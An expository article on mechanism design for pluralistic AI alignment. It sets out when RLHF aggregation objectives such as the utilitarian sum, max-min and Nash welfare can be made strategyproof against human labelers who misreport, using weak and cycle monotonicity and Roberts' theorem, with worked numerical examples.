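# Which pluralistic alignment objectives can be implemented when people report strategically

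## What it means to implement an alignment objective when people can misreport

Pluralistic alignment research studies how to align AI systems that serve people who want different things. Developers usually shape a language model's behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. When people disagree, this procedure has to settle the disagreement somehow. Researchers have therefore begun to study it using social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, and mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs procedures for people who answer in their own interest.

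*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company that builds a chatbot to help high-school students with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of them come from high-income families and prefer answers about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, information about the grant may decide whether they can afford college. Because the company trains a single chatbot on everyone's feedback, it ends up offering less of that information.

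Although nobody lied in this story, a low-income student who understood the process would have a reason to exaggerate, for instance by marking down every answer that omits the grant, however good it is otherwise. A high-income student could do the same in the other direction. The company wants a procedure that balances the two groups as it intends and under which neither student gains by exaggerating, but for some ways of balancing the groups, no such procedure exists.

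### Rules, objectives and payments

An *alternative* (or outcome) is one thing the procedure can choose, such as a model behaviour, a trained policy or a division of a budget. Each person has a *valuation*, which assigns every alternative a number for how much it is worth to them. A *social choice function*, or *rule*, takes everyone's reported valuations and returns an alternative. The *objective* is the quantity the designer wants to maximise, and it depends on people's true valuations, which the designer never sees. A rule that maximises the total reported value may not maximise the total true value if people misreport.

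*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models RLHF this way. Each labeler has a private reward function and values a policy by the average reward it earns under that function. A labeler misreports by labeling comparisons as someone with a different reward function would.

A rule may include *payments*, which each person makes or receives after everyone has reported. The usual assumption is *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that a person's utility is their value for the outcome minus the money they pay, v(x) − p. A dollar then matters equally to a person whatever the outcome and however much they have already paid, which is a strong assumption when one of the groups is defined by low income.

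Honest reporting is a *dominant strategy* for a person if no other report would serve them better, whatever others report. A rule is *strategyproof* (many papers write "dominant-strategy incentive compatible") if this holds for everyone. A rule is *implementable* if some payment scheme makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. The scheme has to work for every valuation a person might hold, because the designer must fix it before learning which one they actually hold.

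These definitions assume that people report their valuations directly, which real procedures rarely have them do. RLHF collects comparisons, and other procedures use ratings, bids or rounds of negotiation. The *revelation principle*, a standard result in mechanism design, shows why it is enough to study direct rules. Suppose a procedure gives each person a dominant strategy for every valuation they might hold. Then a direct rule can collect each person's valuation and play the strategy that is dominant for it on their behalf. Misreporting only makes the rule play a strategy meant for a different valuation, and that strategy was never better for the person in the original procedure. Honesty is therefore dominant in the direct rule, and the outcomes are the same as before. The principle is mostly useful for ruling objectives out, because if no direct rule implements an objective in dominant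 strategies, no indirect procedure does either.

Implementability concerns only incentives. It does not guarantee that comparisons carry enough information, and often they do not. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that two populations can produce identical win rates between two answers and still differ in how much total utility each answer brings. For example, a population of indifferent people cannot be distinguished from one split evenly into two strongly opposed camps if each person makes only one comparison, but under mild conditions two comparisons per person are enough.

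### Four objectives and one table

The *utilitarian* objective is the sum or weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The *egalitarian* (max-min) objective is the utility of the worst-off person or group. *Nash welfare* is the product of everyone's utilities, or their geometric mean, which ranks alternatives the same way. It makes sense only when utilities are not negative. *Proportionality* requires that a group's influence on the outcome, or its benefit from it, match its share of the population.

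Suppose two people disagree about two model behaviours, a and b.

| | Behaviour a | Behaviour b |
|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Value to person 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum (utilitarian) | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum (egalitarian) | 1 | 2 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 3 | 6 |

Alternative b scores best on all three measures, so the objectives give the same result on this table, but they can rank other alternatives differently. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the first answer has a higher product and a higher minimum. The product and the minimum can also give different rankings. If one alternative is worth 2 to each of two people and another is worth 10 to one and 1 to the other, the second has the higher product (10 against 4) but the lower minimum (1 against 2).

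Proportionality can mean equal influence or equal benefit, and the two can lead to different choices of model. Equal influence for persons 1 and 2 requires a mixture, a model that follows a and b half the time each, which is worth 2 on average to person 1 and 2.5 to person 2. Equal benefit can be a weaker requirement. If it means that each of the two should get at least half of what their favourite behaviour would bring them, 1.5 apiece is enough and b alone qualifies. Halpern and colleagues describe a training approach close to the mixture. Developers fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split of opinion in the population, and the system can then sample among the policies these reward models induce.

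### With payments and without

Person 2 likes a best but gets b. If person 2 reports a value of 0.5 for b instead of 2, the sums become 4 for a and 3.5 for b, the minimums become 1 and 0.5, and the products become 3 and 1.5. The rule then switches to a, whichever of the three it maximises. Person 2's true values are unchanged, so person 2 gains one unit of utility by lying and person 1 loses two.

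Payments can remove the incentive to lie when the objective is the sum. If person 2 must pay 2 whenever the rule picks a, the lie leaves person 2 with 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 they get by reporting honestly. The same charge removes the incentive whatever person 2's valuations are. Given person 1's report, the sum favours a exactly when person 2 values a above b by more than 2, which is also exactly when a is worth the charge to person 2. Person 2 cannot lower the charge by misreporting, because it depends only on person 1's report.

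It is less obvious whether such prices exist for the minimum or the product. A rule that fails a test called weak monotonicity has no such prices. When people may hold any valuation over three or more alternatives, Roberts' theorem rules out almost everything except weighted sums.

Often, though, payments are not possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid them because they regard them as impractical in many real applications. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) makes a similar point about navigation apps that tune a language model on drivers' feedback, where settling payments with every user for every question would cost too much.

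Without payments, strategyproofness has a simple shape. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove it for people whose utilities are linear in a fixed set of features. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it amounts to this: the other people's reports fix a menu for each person, and the outcome is that person's favourite item on it. (The menus have to fit together, since everyone gets the same outcome.)

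The same reasoning applies to the table. Person 2's menu contains a, b or both, so the result can depend on which behaviour person 2 prefers but not on how strongly. The lie worked because all three objectives also depend on the strength of that preference. So without payments, no strategyproof rule maximises the sum, the minimum or the product, even with two people and two behaviours.

With only two behaviours, a designer can use majority vote, which is strategyproof but ignores intensity. With three or more, the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, leaves few strategyproof options. The theorem, as An and Du (2026) state it in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, is that every deterministic voting rule over at least three alternatives is manipulable if it is onto and non-dictatorial. A rule is *onto* if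 each alternative wins under some set of reports, and *non-dictatorial* if there is no person whose favourite always wins. It is *manipulable* if in at least one situation someone gains by submitting a false ranking. The theorem assumes that the *domain*, the set of preferences a person may have, contains every possible ranking.

Relaxing any of the theorem's assumptions may make a strategyproof rule possible. A designer can limit the choice to two alternatives, though this is usually a severe restriction because a language model has countless possible answers. The rule can also use chance. Random dictatorship picks a person at random and does what that person most wants, so nobody gains by misreporting. Finally, people's preferences may be less varied than the theorem allows. If the alternatives lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite point,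 choosing the median of the reported favourites is strategyproof.

An and Du note that a voting rule trained as a neural network is in principle as manipulable as any other, provided it is deterministic, onto and non-dictatorial. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this result to RLHF by translating each training problem into an election in which the policy's actions are the candidates. Neither result shows how often people would have an opportunity to manipulate the rule. A rule counts as manipulable whether someone could gain by lying in one situation out of a million or every day.

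### Why ordinary RLHF can reward misreporting

RLHF is a rule for combining preferences, though its designers did not choose it as one. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rankings match because training adjusts each answer's reward until its predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it might face, equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so answers with higher win rates end up with higher rewards.

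The result describes an idealised case. In Halpern and colleagues' version, the learner is given the population's preference between every pair of answers and can score each answer independently. Real reward models are trained on sparse data and share parameters across answers, and this sharing can lead a model to reverse even a unanimous preference.

Borda count differs from the utilitarian objective even when everyone is honest. In the Pell Grant example, telling students about the grant has higher average utility because it helps a few people a great deal and mildly inconveniences the rest, but it has a lower Borda score because most people prefer other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average-utility ordering from preference comparisons alone.

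The argument about incentives relies on a fact long known from voting theory, that Borda count can reward insincere ballots. Suppose three annotators compare every pair of four answers, p, q, r and s. Two rank them p, q, r, s, and the third ranks them q, p, r, s. Each answer's Borda score is its number of pairwise wins, so p scores 8, q 7, r 3 and s 0, and p comes first. If the third annotator falsely reports preferring both r and s to p, the scores become 6 for p, 7 for q, 4 for r and 1 for s. The third annotator's favourite, q, then wins, although the other two prefer p to q and no label comparing p with q has changed.

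This depends on what the developer does with the scores. The example assumes that training drives the model towards the single highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that keeps choosing at random between two options, with probabilities that follow the learned scores. They find that RLHF has the same average effects as a random dictatorship, which is strategyproof, if utilities are linear, labels contain no noise and each annotator's weight stays the same across questions. Each annotator then controls a fixed share of the model's average behaviour, and a false label only directs part of that share towards something the annotator does not want. Deployed systems probably fall between these two idealisations, since training strongly favours high-scoring answers but also penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

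### Evidence about real annotators

It is much less clear whether people who label answers for language models misreport strategically. An and Du treat annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but they support this with the Borda argument and list resistance to strategic feedback among the field's open problems. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that labelers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Neither survey cites a documented case. Halpern and colleagues' survey of this kind of aggregation has no section on strategic reporting.

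Hao and Duan write that recent studies find workers may misreport their preference feedback. Their concrete examples are weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain so that their forecast carries more weight, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who give false answers to screening questions to get into better-paid tasks. In neither case is the person reporting a preference between two answers.

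*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in a related setting, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Participants who learned that their choices would train an AI to play held out for fair splits more often than the others, even when this cost them money, and they kept doing so after the training had stopped. Being a source of training data changed their behaviour, though the change was not clearly strategic. Kool acknowledges in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis article about the study, that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

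Recommendation systems offer better evidence of intent. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studied 750 people using a custom music player. Half expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the other half heard only that researchers would use their behaviour to learn about musical tastes. The comparison showed that people adapt their behaviour to shape their later recommendations. In a survey, many admitted to "gaming" their algorithm, though a sizeable share said they had no wish to manipulate it. However, each user was steering a system that served only them, so they had nobody else's preferences to outweigh.

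The lack of documented cases of strategic misreporting among RLHF annotators may only mean that few people have looked, or it may reflect who the annotators have been. A contractor who labels a few hundred comparisons among many thousands has little influence and often no stake in the finished model. An advocacy group, a company or a government reporting on behalf of a large population would have both influence and a stake, and such reporters would become more common under pluralistic alignment proposals that give groups an explicit say.

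## The monotonicity test for an aggregation rule

The charge that kept person 2 honest under the sum is one of the standard payments in mechanism design. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study groups that share the cost of fine-tuning one language model. They note that these payments work only for objectives that are sums, which excludes Nash welfare and the objective of MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Other payments might still work for these objectives, and there are too many to try one by one. But if a rule fails weak monotonicity, no payments can make honest reporting optimal, so there is no need to search.

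### Two honesty constraints

Hold everyone else's reports fixed and consider one person. Suppose the rule picks x if this person reports the valuation v, and y if they report v′. Two reports that lead to the same outcome must cost the same, since otherwise the person would always submit the cheaper one. Each outcome therefore has a single price, p(x) or p(y). Honest reporting is a dominant strategy only if neither valuation gives a reason to imitate the other:

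- with valuation v: v(x) − p(x) ≥ v(y) − p(y)
- with valuation v′: v′(y) − p(y) ≥ v′(x) − p(x)

Adding the two lines puts both prices on both sides, so they cancel. What remains is

v′(y) − v′(x) ≥ v(y) − v(x).

If a person's new report moves the outcome from x to y, their reported value for y relative to x must not have fallen. This condition, called *weak monotonicity*, must hold for every person, every pair of valuations and every combination of reports from the others. *Weak monotonicity characterizes deterministic dominant-strategy implementation* (Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues, 2006) derives it in the same way.

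The monotonicity condition is a standard tool in impossibility proofs because a single violation shows that a rule is not truthful. For example, *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023) uses it to prove a limit on how well any truthful procedure can divide tasks among machines.

We can apply it to the two-person table by changing person 1's values for a and b from (1, 3) to (10, 13) and keeping person 2's at (3, 2).

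| Person 1's values for a and b | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 4 against 5, so b | 1 against 2, so b | 3 against 6, so b |
| (10, 13) | 13 against 15, so b | 3 against 2, so a | 30 against 26, so a |

Person 1's preference for b over a grows from 2 to 3. The sum still selects b, but max-min and Nash welfare both switch to a, which violates weak monotonicity.

The same conflict shows up in the prices. Someone with values (1, 3) must be willing to take b, so b can cost at most 2 more than a. Someone with values (10, 13) must be willing to take a, so b must cost at least 3 more than a, and no pair of prices meets both conditions.

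Under Nash welfare, with person 2 at (3, 2), the product favours b when 2·v(b) exceeds 3·v(a), so b's advantage for person 1 must exceed half of v(a). The trouble is that the right surcharge for b would then be half of person 1's own value for a, which only person 1 can report. Under the sum, b's advantage has to exceed 1, which comes entirely from person 2's report.

More generally, a person's choice at given prices depends only on the differences between their values for the outcomes. If person 1's values all rise by 9, then whatever the prices are, person 1 makes the same choice as before. The minimum and the product also depend on how high the values are, which can't be inferred from choices at any prices.

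*Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"* (2006) contains an example of this failure in which values fall instead of rising. Two people each receive one of two objects. Person 2 values them at 1 and 2. When person 1's values drop from (4, 10) to (0.5, 2), max-min moves person 1 from the first object to the second, even though the second is now worth only 1.5 more to person 1 than the first, down from 6.

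### Rescaling the rewards

If the size of the values causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to put everyone's rewards on a common scale. Sun and colleagues follow earlier RLHF work in assuming that rewards are never negative and that each group's rewards either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1.

When there are two alternatives, a scale from 0 to 1 preserves only which one the person prefers, but with four it preserves enough other information for the earlier problem to recur.

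| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, first report | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 1, second report | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

Alternatives c and d are each worthless to somebody, so they score zero on both the minimum and the product. After the first report b wins, with a minimum of 0.3 against 0.1 and a product of 0.15 against 0.06. After the second report a wins, with a minimum of 0.55 against 0.3 and a product of 0.33 against 0.30, even though person 1's preference for b over a has risen from 0.4 to 0.45. The price gap between b and a would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.45, which is impossible. Alternatives c and d fix the ends of person 1's scale, but the values of a and b can still rise together between them.

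Requiring each person's rewards to add up to 1 does not help either. We can divide the original table by 100 and assign person 1's remainder to d and person 2's to c. Person 1's rewards then change from (0.01, 0.03, 0, 0.96) to (0.10, 0.13, 0, 0.77) while person 2's stay at (0.03, 0.02, 0.95, 0), and both rules switch from b to a as before.

These examples require the rule to choose a single alternative, so mixtures need separate treatment. A model that could mix c and d half and half would give each person 0.5 after the first report, which beats b on both measures.

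### Longer chains of reports

A rule can pass the pairwise test even when no payments would make truthful reporting optimal. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example with one person, three outcomes and only three possible valuations.

| Valuation | Value of x | Value of y | Value of z | Rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 55 | 70 | x |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 85 | y |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 75 | z |

Every pair of valuations satisfies weak monotonicity, but no prices make truthful reporting best for everyone. If x is free, y must cost at least 55, or someone with valuation 1 would claim valuation 2. And z must cost at least 25 more than y, or someone with valuation 2 would claim valuation 3, so z must cost at least 80. But someone with valuation 3 gets only 75 from z and would rather claim valuation 1 and take x for free.

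*Cycle monotonicity* extends the test to chains like this one. For any finite list of valuations v₁, …, v_k, let x₁, …, x_k be the outcomes the rule picks for them. Before payments, the holder of v_i would lose v_i(x_i) − v_i(x_{i+1}) by reporting the next valuation on the list, with the first valuation following the last. Cycle monotonicity requires these losses to add up to at least zero for every such list. In the example they are −55, −25 and 75, which add up to −5. Weak monotonicity is the same requirement for lists of two.

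Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a rule is implementable if and only if it is cyclically monotone. Archer and Kleinberg, in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*, call this the most general result of its kind because it holds for any set of outcomes and any domain. One direction follows from the earlier argument, since adding the honesty constraints around a cycle cancels all the prices.

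Proving the other direction requires constructing payments. *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, by Müller, Perea and Wolf, adapts Rochet's construction to a weaker notion of honesty, using the same idea. Each valuation is a point, and the arrow from v to w has length equal to the value that someone with valuation v would lose by reporting w. One valuation is chosen as the base, and there is no charge for reporting it. The charge for any other report is the length of the shortest route from that valuation to the base. Lengths can be negative, but if no cycle has a negative total length, repeating a cycle never shortens a route, and the charges are finite.

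These charges make honesty optimal. One path from v to the base goes through w, so the charge for v is at most the length of the arrow from v to w plus the charge for w. Reporting w when the truth is v therefore never saves more in payments than it loses in value.

In the example, suppose valuation 3 put 80 on z instead of 75. The cycle then adds up to zero, and with valuation 1 as the base, the shortest routes give charges of 0 for x, 55 for y and 80 for z. Someone with valuation 2 nets 5 from either y or z, so they have no reason to lie. People with the other two valuations have no reason to lie either.

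Checking every cycle is laborious. In 2008, Archer and Kleinberg knew of only one mechanism in the computer science literature whose designers had enforced the cycle inequalities directly. Sun and colleagues leave a simpler condition for training rules to future work.

### When checking pairs is enough

The pairwise test, weak monotonicity, is often sufficient. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved this for deterministic rules over finitely many outcomes on several domains, including the domain of all non-negative valuations. Saks and Yu extended the result in 2005 to every *convex* domain, meaning one that contains the average of any two of its valuations.

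The theorem doesn't apply to the example with three valuations because its domain is three isolated points. On a convex domain, the rule would also have to assign outcomes to all the valuations in between, and any such assignment with finitely many outcomes would violate weak monotonicity for some pair of valuations.

Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues, in *Monotonicity and Implementability*, show that the result also covers rules that choose among finitely many lotteries. They also prove a converse. If a domain has at least two dimensions and is not convex, even after including its boundary, then some rule over finitely many lotteries passes the pairwise test without being implementable. (Adding a constant to all of a person's values changes no honesty constraint, so for this purpose valuations that differ by a constant count as one.)

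Whether the domain is convex depends on how developers scale rewards. If every valuation has a lowest value of exactly 0 and a highest value of exactly 1, the domain is not convex. For example, the average of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5, 0), whose highest value is 0.5. On that scale, failing the pairwise test still disqualifies a rule, but passing it may not be enough to show that the rule can be implemented. Sun and colleagues use a looser scale, on which the highest value is 1 and no value is below 0. That domain becomes convex if valuations that differ only by a constant are treated as the same. The domain is also convex when rewards add up to 1.

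For deterministic rules, the pairwise test can be enough even on some non-convex domains. *When is a monotone function cyclically monotone?* (Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy, 2021) gives conditions for this, chiefly that the domain has no holes. Its main application is to buyers who regard goods as substitutes, so it does not transfer directly to rewards for model outputs. However, *Interdependent Public Projects* (Cohen, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) treats convexity as the dividing line between settings where the workable pairwise test is enough and settings that need the full cycle condition.

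### Stochastic policies and infinitely many outcomes

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Sun and colleagues represent it as a probability distribution over possible outputs. Even with two possible answers, there are infinitely many such distributions.

Whether this matters depends on how the developer chooses the final model. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues train one model on each reward, blend the models into a finite set of hybrids and pick the best one. That is a choice among finitely many lotteries, so the pairwise test is conclusive on a convex domain. Ordinary training can end at any distribution, and in that case a rule can pass the test even though no payments would make truthful reporting optimal.

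The supplement by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a case with two identical items for sale, which applies equally well to a model that can add one or two worked examples to an answer. A person values the first worked example at v₁ and the second at v₂, both between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule makes the model include at least one with probability (v₁ + 2v₂)/3, and both with probability v₂/3.

If a person's report changes by d₁ in the first value and d₂ in the second, weak monotonicity requires (d₁ + d₂)²/3 ≥ 0, which is always true.

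| Person | Values (v₁, v₂) | Chance of at least one example | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1/2, 0) | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | (3/4, 0) | 1/4 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/6 |

B's report must cost at least 1/24 more than A's to stop A from imitating B, and C's report must cost at least 1/16 more than B's to stop B from imitating C. So C must pay at least 5/48 more than A. But C values the extra probability at only 1/12, or 4/48, so C would imitate A.

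The rule fails because its cross-effects are unequal. Raising the value of the second example makes the first more likely, but raising the value of the first has no effect on the second. No payments can make honest reporting optimal under such a rule. An honest person gets the best item on the menu at the posted prices, so their utility, as a function of their own valuation, is the maximum of a set of straight-line functions and is therefore convex. Its slope with respect to the value of any output is the probability of that output. When this function is smooth, its slopes must have equal cross-effects. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) states that a rule satisfies cycle monotonicity exactly when it gives the slopes of some convex function.

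For smooth rules on a convex domain, this leads to a test that is much easier than checking cycles. Archer and Kleinberg explain that the test uses a matrix showing how each probability responds to each reported value. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which is the weak monotonicity condition again, and symmetric. Rules that are not smooth need more care, but checking two-dimensional slices of the domain is always enough.

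One common form of RLHF passes this test. Suppose training maximises the sum of everyone's rewards minus λ times the model's KL divergence from its starting point, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved. Each answer's final probability is then proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(total reward/λ). As one person raises their reported reward for answer a, the probability of another answer b falls at the rate π(a)π(b)/λ, where π is the final model. Exchanging a and b gives the same rate, so the matrix of these rates is symmetric.

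### Sharing a model when each group reports one number

Archer and Kleinberg note that when a single number describes each person's valuation, the pairwise test, weak monotonicity, is sufficient for a rule to be implementable, even with infinitely many outcomes. We can therefore use it to check whether a rule stays implementable as it gradually becomes more egalitarian.

Suppose a model can answer in several styles, one for each group, and uses style i with probability x_i. Group i values its own style at t_i and the others at zero, so its expected utility is t_i·x_i. The rule chooses the probabilities that maximise the sum of (t_i·x_i)^r / r over all groups. A lower r makes the rule more egalitarian. *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019) describes this family of welfare functions, which gives the plain sum of utilities at r = 1, Nash welfare as r approaches 0,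 and max-min as r falls towards minus infinity.

For r below 1, increasing the probability x_i of style i raises the objective at the rate t_i^r · x_i^(r−1). At the best division this rate must be the same for every style, since otherwise shifting probability from one style to another would raise the objective. So x_i is proportional to t_i^(r/(1−r)).

Whether the rule passes the test depends on the sign of that exponent. When each group reports a single number, weak monotonicity only requires that a group's share never fall when its reported t_i rises. The table gives group 1's share when group 2 reports 1.

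| Rule | Exponent | Share if group 1 reports 1 | Share if group 1 reports 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (r = 1) | none | tie | 100% |
| r = 1/2 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nash welfare (r = 0) | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| r = −1 | −1/2 | 50% | 33% |
| Max-min | −1 | 50% | 20% |

In this setting, payments can make every rule in the family from the sum to Nash welfare strategyproof, but none that is more egalitarian. Between the sum and Nash welfare, the share rises with the report, so suitable payments exist. At Nash welfare, the share doesn't depend on the report, so the rule is strategyproof even without payments. For more egalitarian rules, the share falls as the report rises, so no suitable payments exist.

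Max-min fails the monotonicity test because it gives a larger share to groups that value their own style less. A group that values its style at 4 can report 1, raise its share from 20% to 50% and gain 1.2. To deter this, the payment for reporting 1 would have to be at least 1.2 higher than the payment for reporting 4. But then a group whose true value is 1 would report 4, because it would lose 0.3 in value and save at least 1.2 in payment.

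Where payments exist, Roger Myerson's 1981 work on auctions gives a formula for them. A group that reports t pays t times its share, minus the area under the curve of its share from 0 to t. For r = 1/2, with group 2 reporting 1, the payment is ln(1 + t) − t/(1 + t). A group whose true value is 4 then nets about 2.39 by reporting honestly, 1.81 by reporting 1 and 2.20 by reporting 9.

Researchers have begun to apply Myerson's payment formula to generative models, but for advertisers' bids rather than people's preferences about behaviour. *LLM-Auction* (2025) describes a system in which advertisers bid for influence over a language model's answers. The optimal rule is monotone in each bid, so Myerson's payments would make honest bidding a dominant strategy. But computing them exactly requires summing over all possible answers, so the system uses a simpler payment based directly on the bid.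 *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) instead approximates Myerson's payments numerically for an image generator whose rule is only roughly monotone. With the rival bid fixed at 0.3, relative regret, a measure of what an advertiser forgoes by bidding honestly, stayed below 4% at all nine true values tested. Advertisers may therefore gain little from lying when a rule is nearly monotone, but max-min is far from monotone.

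The sharing example relies on groups being free to report how strongly they feel. If the developer rescales every group's highest reward to 1, all the t_i become 1 and groups can misreport only their favourite style. But max-min fails again, even on the 0-to-1 scale, when there is a third answer that both sides can accept. Suppose person 1 values answers b, c and d at (t, 0, 1), person 2 values them at (0.5, 1, 0), and the model can mix them freely. When t is 0.6, max-min gives b a probability of 91% and c the rest. When t rises to 1, b's probability drops to 67%, so person 1 would do better to understate how good b is. Nash welfare chooses b with certainty in both cases, so it passes this particular comparison.

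The ranking of the rules can even reverse depending on what people are able to misreport. Plaut studies users who send data through a network without paying. Each user's utility is their transmission rate and depends on which links they need, so nobody has a private intensity to understate. In that setting, max-min is the only rule in the family that a strategyproof mechanism can implement in general, while Nash welfare and the sum both fail.

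## Roberts' theorem and the preference domains where it holds

Weak monotonicity and cycle monotonicity are conditions for checking one rule at a time. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts described every rule that payments can make strategyproof when people may hold any valuation. Actual valuations are usually more restricted, and later work has studied which restrictions allow payments to make other rules strategyproof.

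### What the theorem rules out

Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the theorem for a finite set of at least three alternatives. Each person may assign any real number to each alternative, and each alternative wins under some set of reports. If a deterministic rule is implementable under these conditions, there are fixed weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none negative and not all zero, and a fixed bonus κ(a) for each alternative a, such that the rule always picks an alternative with the highest score

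λ₁v₁(a) + … + λₙvₙ(a) + κ(a).

A rule of this form is an *affine maximizer*. In the original two-person table, person 1 values a and b at 1 and 3, and person 2 values them at 3 and 2. With weights of 1 and 3, a scores 10 and b scores 9, so a wins. A bonus of 2 for b would make b win. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) interprets the bonuses as social values that individual preferences leave out, such as the welfare of future generations. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same form as these bonuses if the alternatives are whole policies, because it depends on the policy and not on anyone's report.

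A designer can favour a disadvantaged group by giving it a larger weight, but must fix that weight before seeing any reports. Roberts' theorem therefore excludes max-min, which in effect gives all the weight to whoever is worst off according to the reports. Dictatorship is the special case where one person has all the weight, and it is the only option the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows when there are no payments.

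### Where the weights come from

Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, describe Roberts' own proof as somewhat "magical". Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan (2009) give two others in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*. One keeps Roberts' central idea and simplifies the construction around it. The other starts from the monotonicity conditions and assumes that each person can bring about any alternative by choosing what to report, whatever the others report. The steps below follow Carbajal and colleagues, who model their argument on Lavi and colleagues' work.

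If the rule picks a, and everyone's reports then change so that each person's value for a rises relative to every other alternative, the rule must still pick a. Roberts called this condition *positive association of differences*. We can derive it from weak monotonicity by changing the reports one person at a time. If the first person's new report moved the outcome from a to b, weak monotonicity would be violated, because that person's value for b relative to a has fallen. So a still wins after the first change, and by the same argument after every later one.

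For any two alternatives x and y, a person's advantage for x is how much more they value x than y. With two people, these advantages are the coordinates of a point in a plane. If x wins at one point, y cannot win at any point where both advantages are larger. This holds whatever people report about other alternatives, because they could rate all of those so low that only x or y could win. The plane therefore splits, apart from the boundary, into a region where x beats y and a region where y beats x.

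A third alternative, z, limits the shape of these regions. Suppose x beats y at the advantages α, and y beats z at the advantages β. If people report advantages of x over y that slightly exceed α, advantages of y over z that slightly exceed β, and far lower values for every other alternative, the rule can pick neither y nor z. It therefore picks x, whose advantages over z slightly exceed α + β. So x must beat z at α + β whenever x beats y at α and y beats z at β.

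Majority vote fails this requirement. Suppose x's advantages over y for three people are (1, 1, −5), and y's advantages over z are (1, −5, 1). Then x beats y and y beats z, each by two votes to one. But x's advantages over z are (2, −4, −4), so z beats x.

The regions for different pairs may still be shifted relative to each other. The shift for x against y is the amount by which everyone must equally favour x over y before x beats y. The shift for x against z is the shift for x against y plus the shift for y against z, so each shift is the difference between two alternatives' fixed bonuses. Once we subtract the bonuses, every pair has the same winning region.

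That region contains the sum of any two of its points. It also contains half of any of its points, because if the half were on the losing side, doubling it would put the original point there too. The region therefore contains the midpoint between any two of its points, which makes it convex. A convex region and its mirror image can fill the plane only if a straight line divides them, and the coefficients of that line are the two people's weights. With more people, the line becomes a hyperplane. No weight can be negative, because raising everyone's advantage for x never makes x lose.

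### Two alternatives, and ties

The argument requires a third alternative, and the theorem fails with only two. Carbajal and colleagues show that a rule choosing between x and y is implementable exactly when each person faces a cutoff that depends only on the others' reports. The rule picks x if the person values x over y by more than the cutoff, and y if by less. Majority vote and many rules that protect people who stand to lose meet this condition.

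Suppose y is the current model and x is a proposed update. A developer could adopt the update unless someone would lose more than 1 from it. To make honesty optimal, the developer pays everyone 1 if the update is adopted and nothing otherwise. Someone who would lose 0.5 from the update then prefers to let it pass, while someone who would lose 2 prefers to block it. No fixed weights produce this rule, since one person's loss of 2 blocks the update however much others would gain. Unlike max-min, this rule uses only the difference between each person's values for x and y.

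Marchant and Mishra's *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives* identifies the further conditions that would restore the weighted sum. Without them, a developer deciding whether to adopt a single update has far more rules to choose from than one picking among three candidate models. This freedom is lost over a series of updates if people look ahead, because they are then choosing among many possible sequences.

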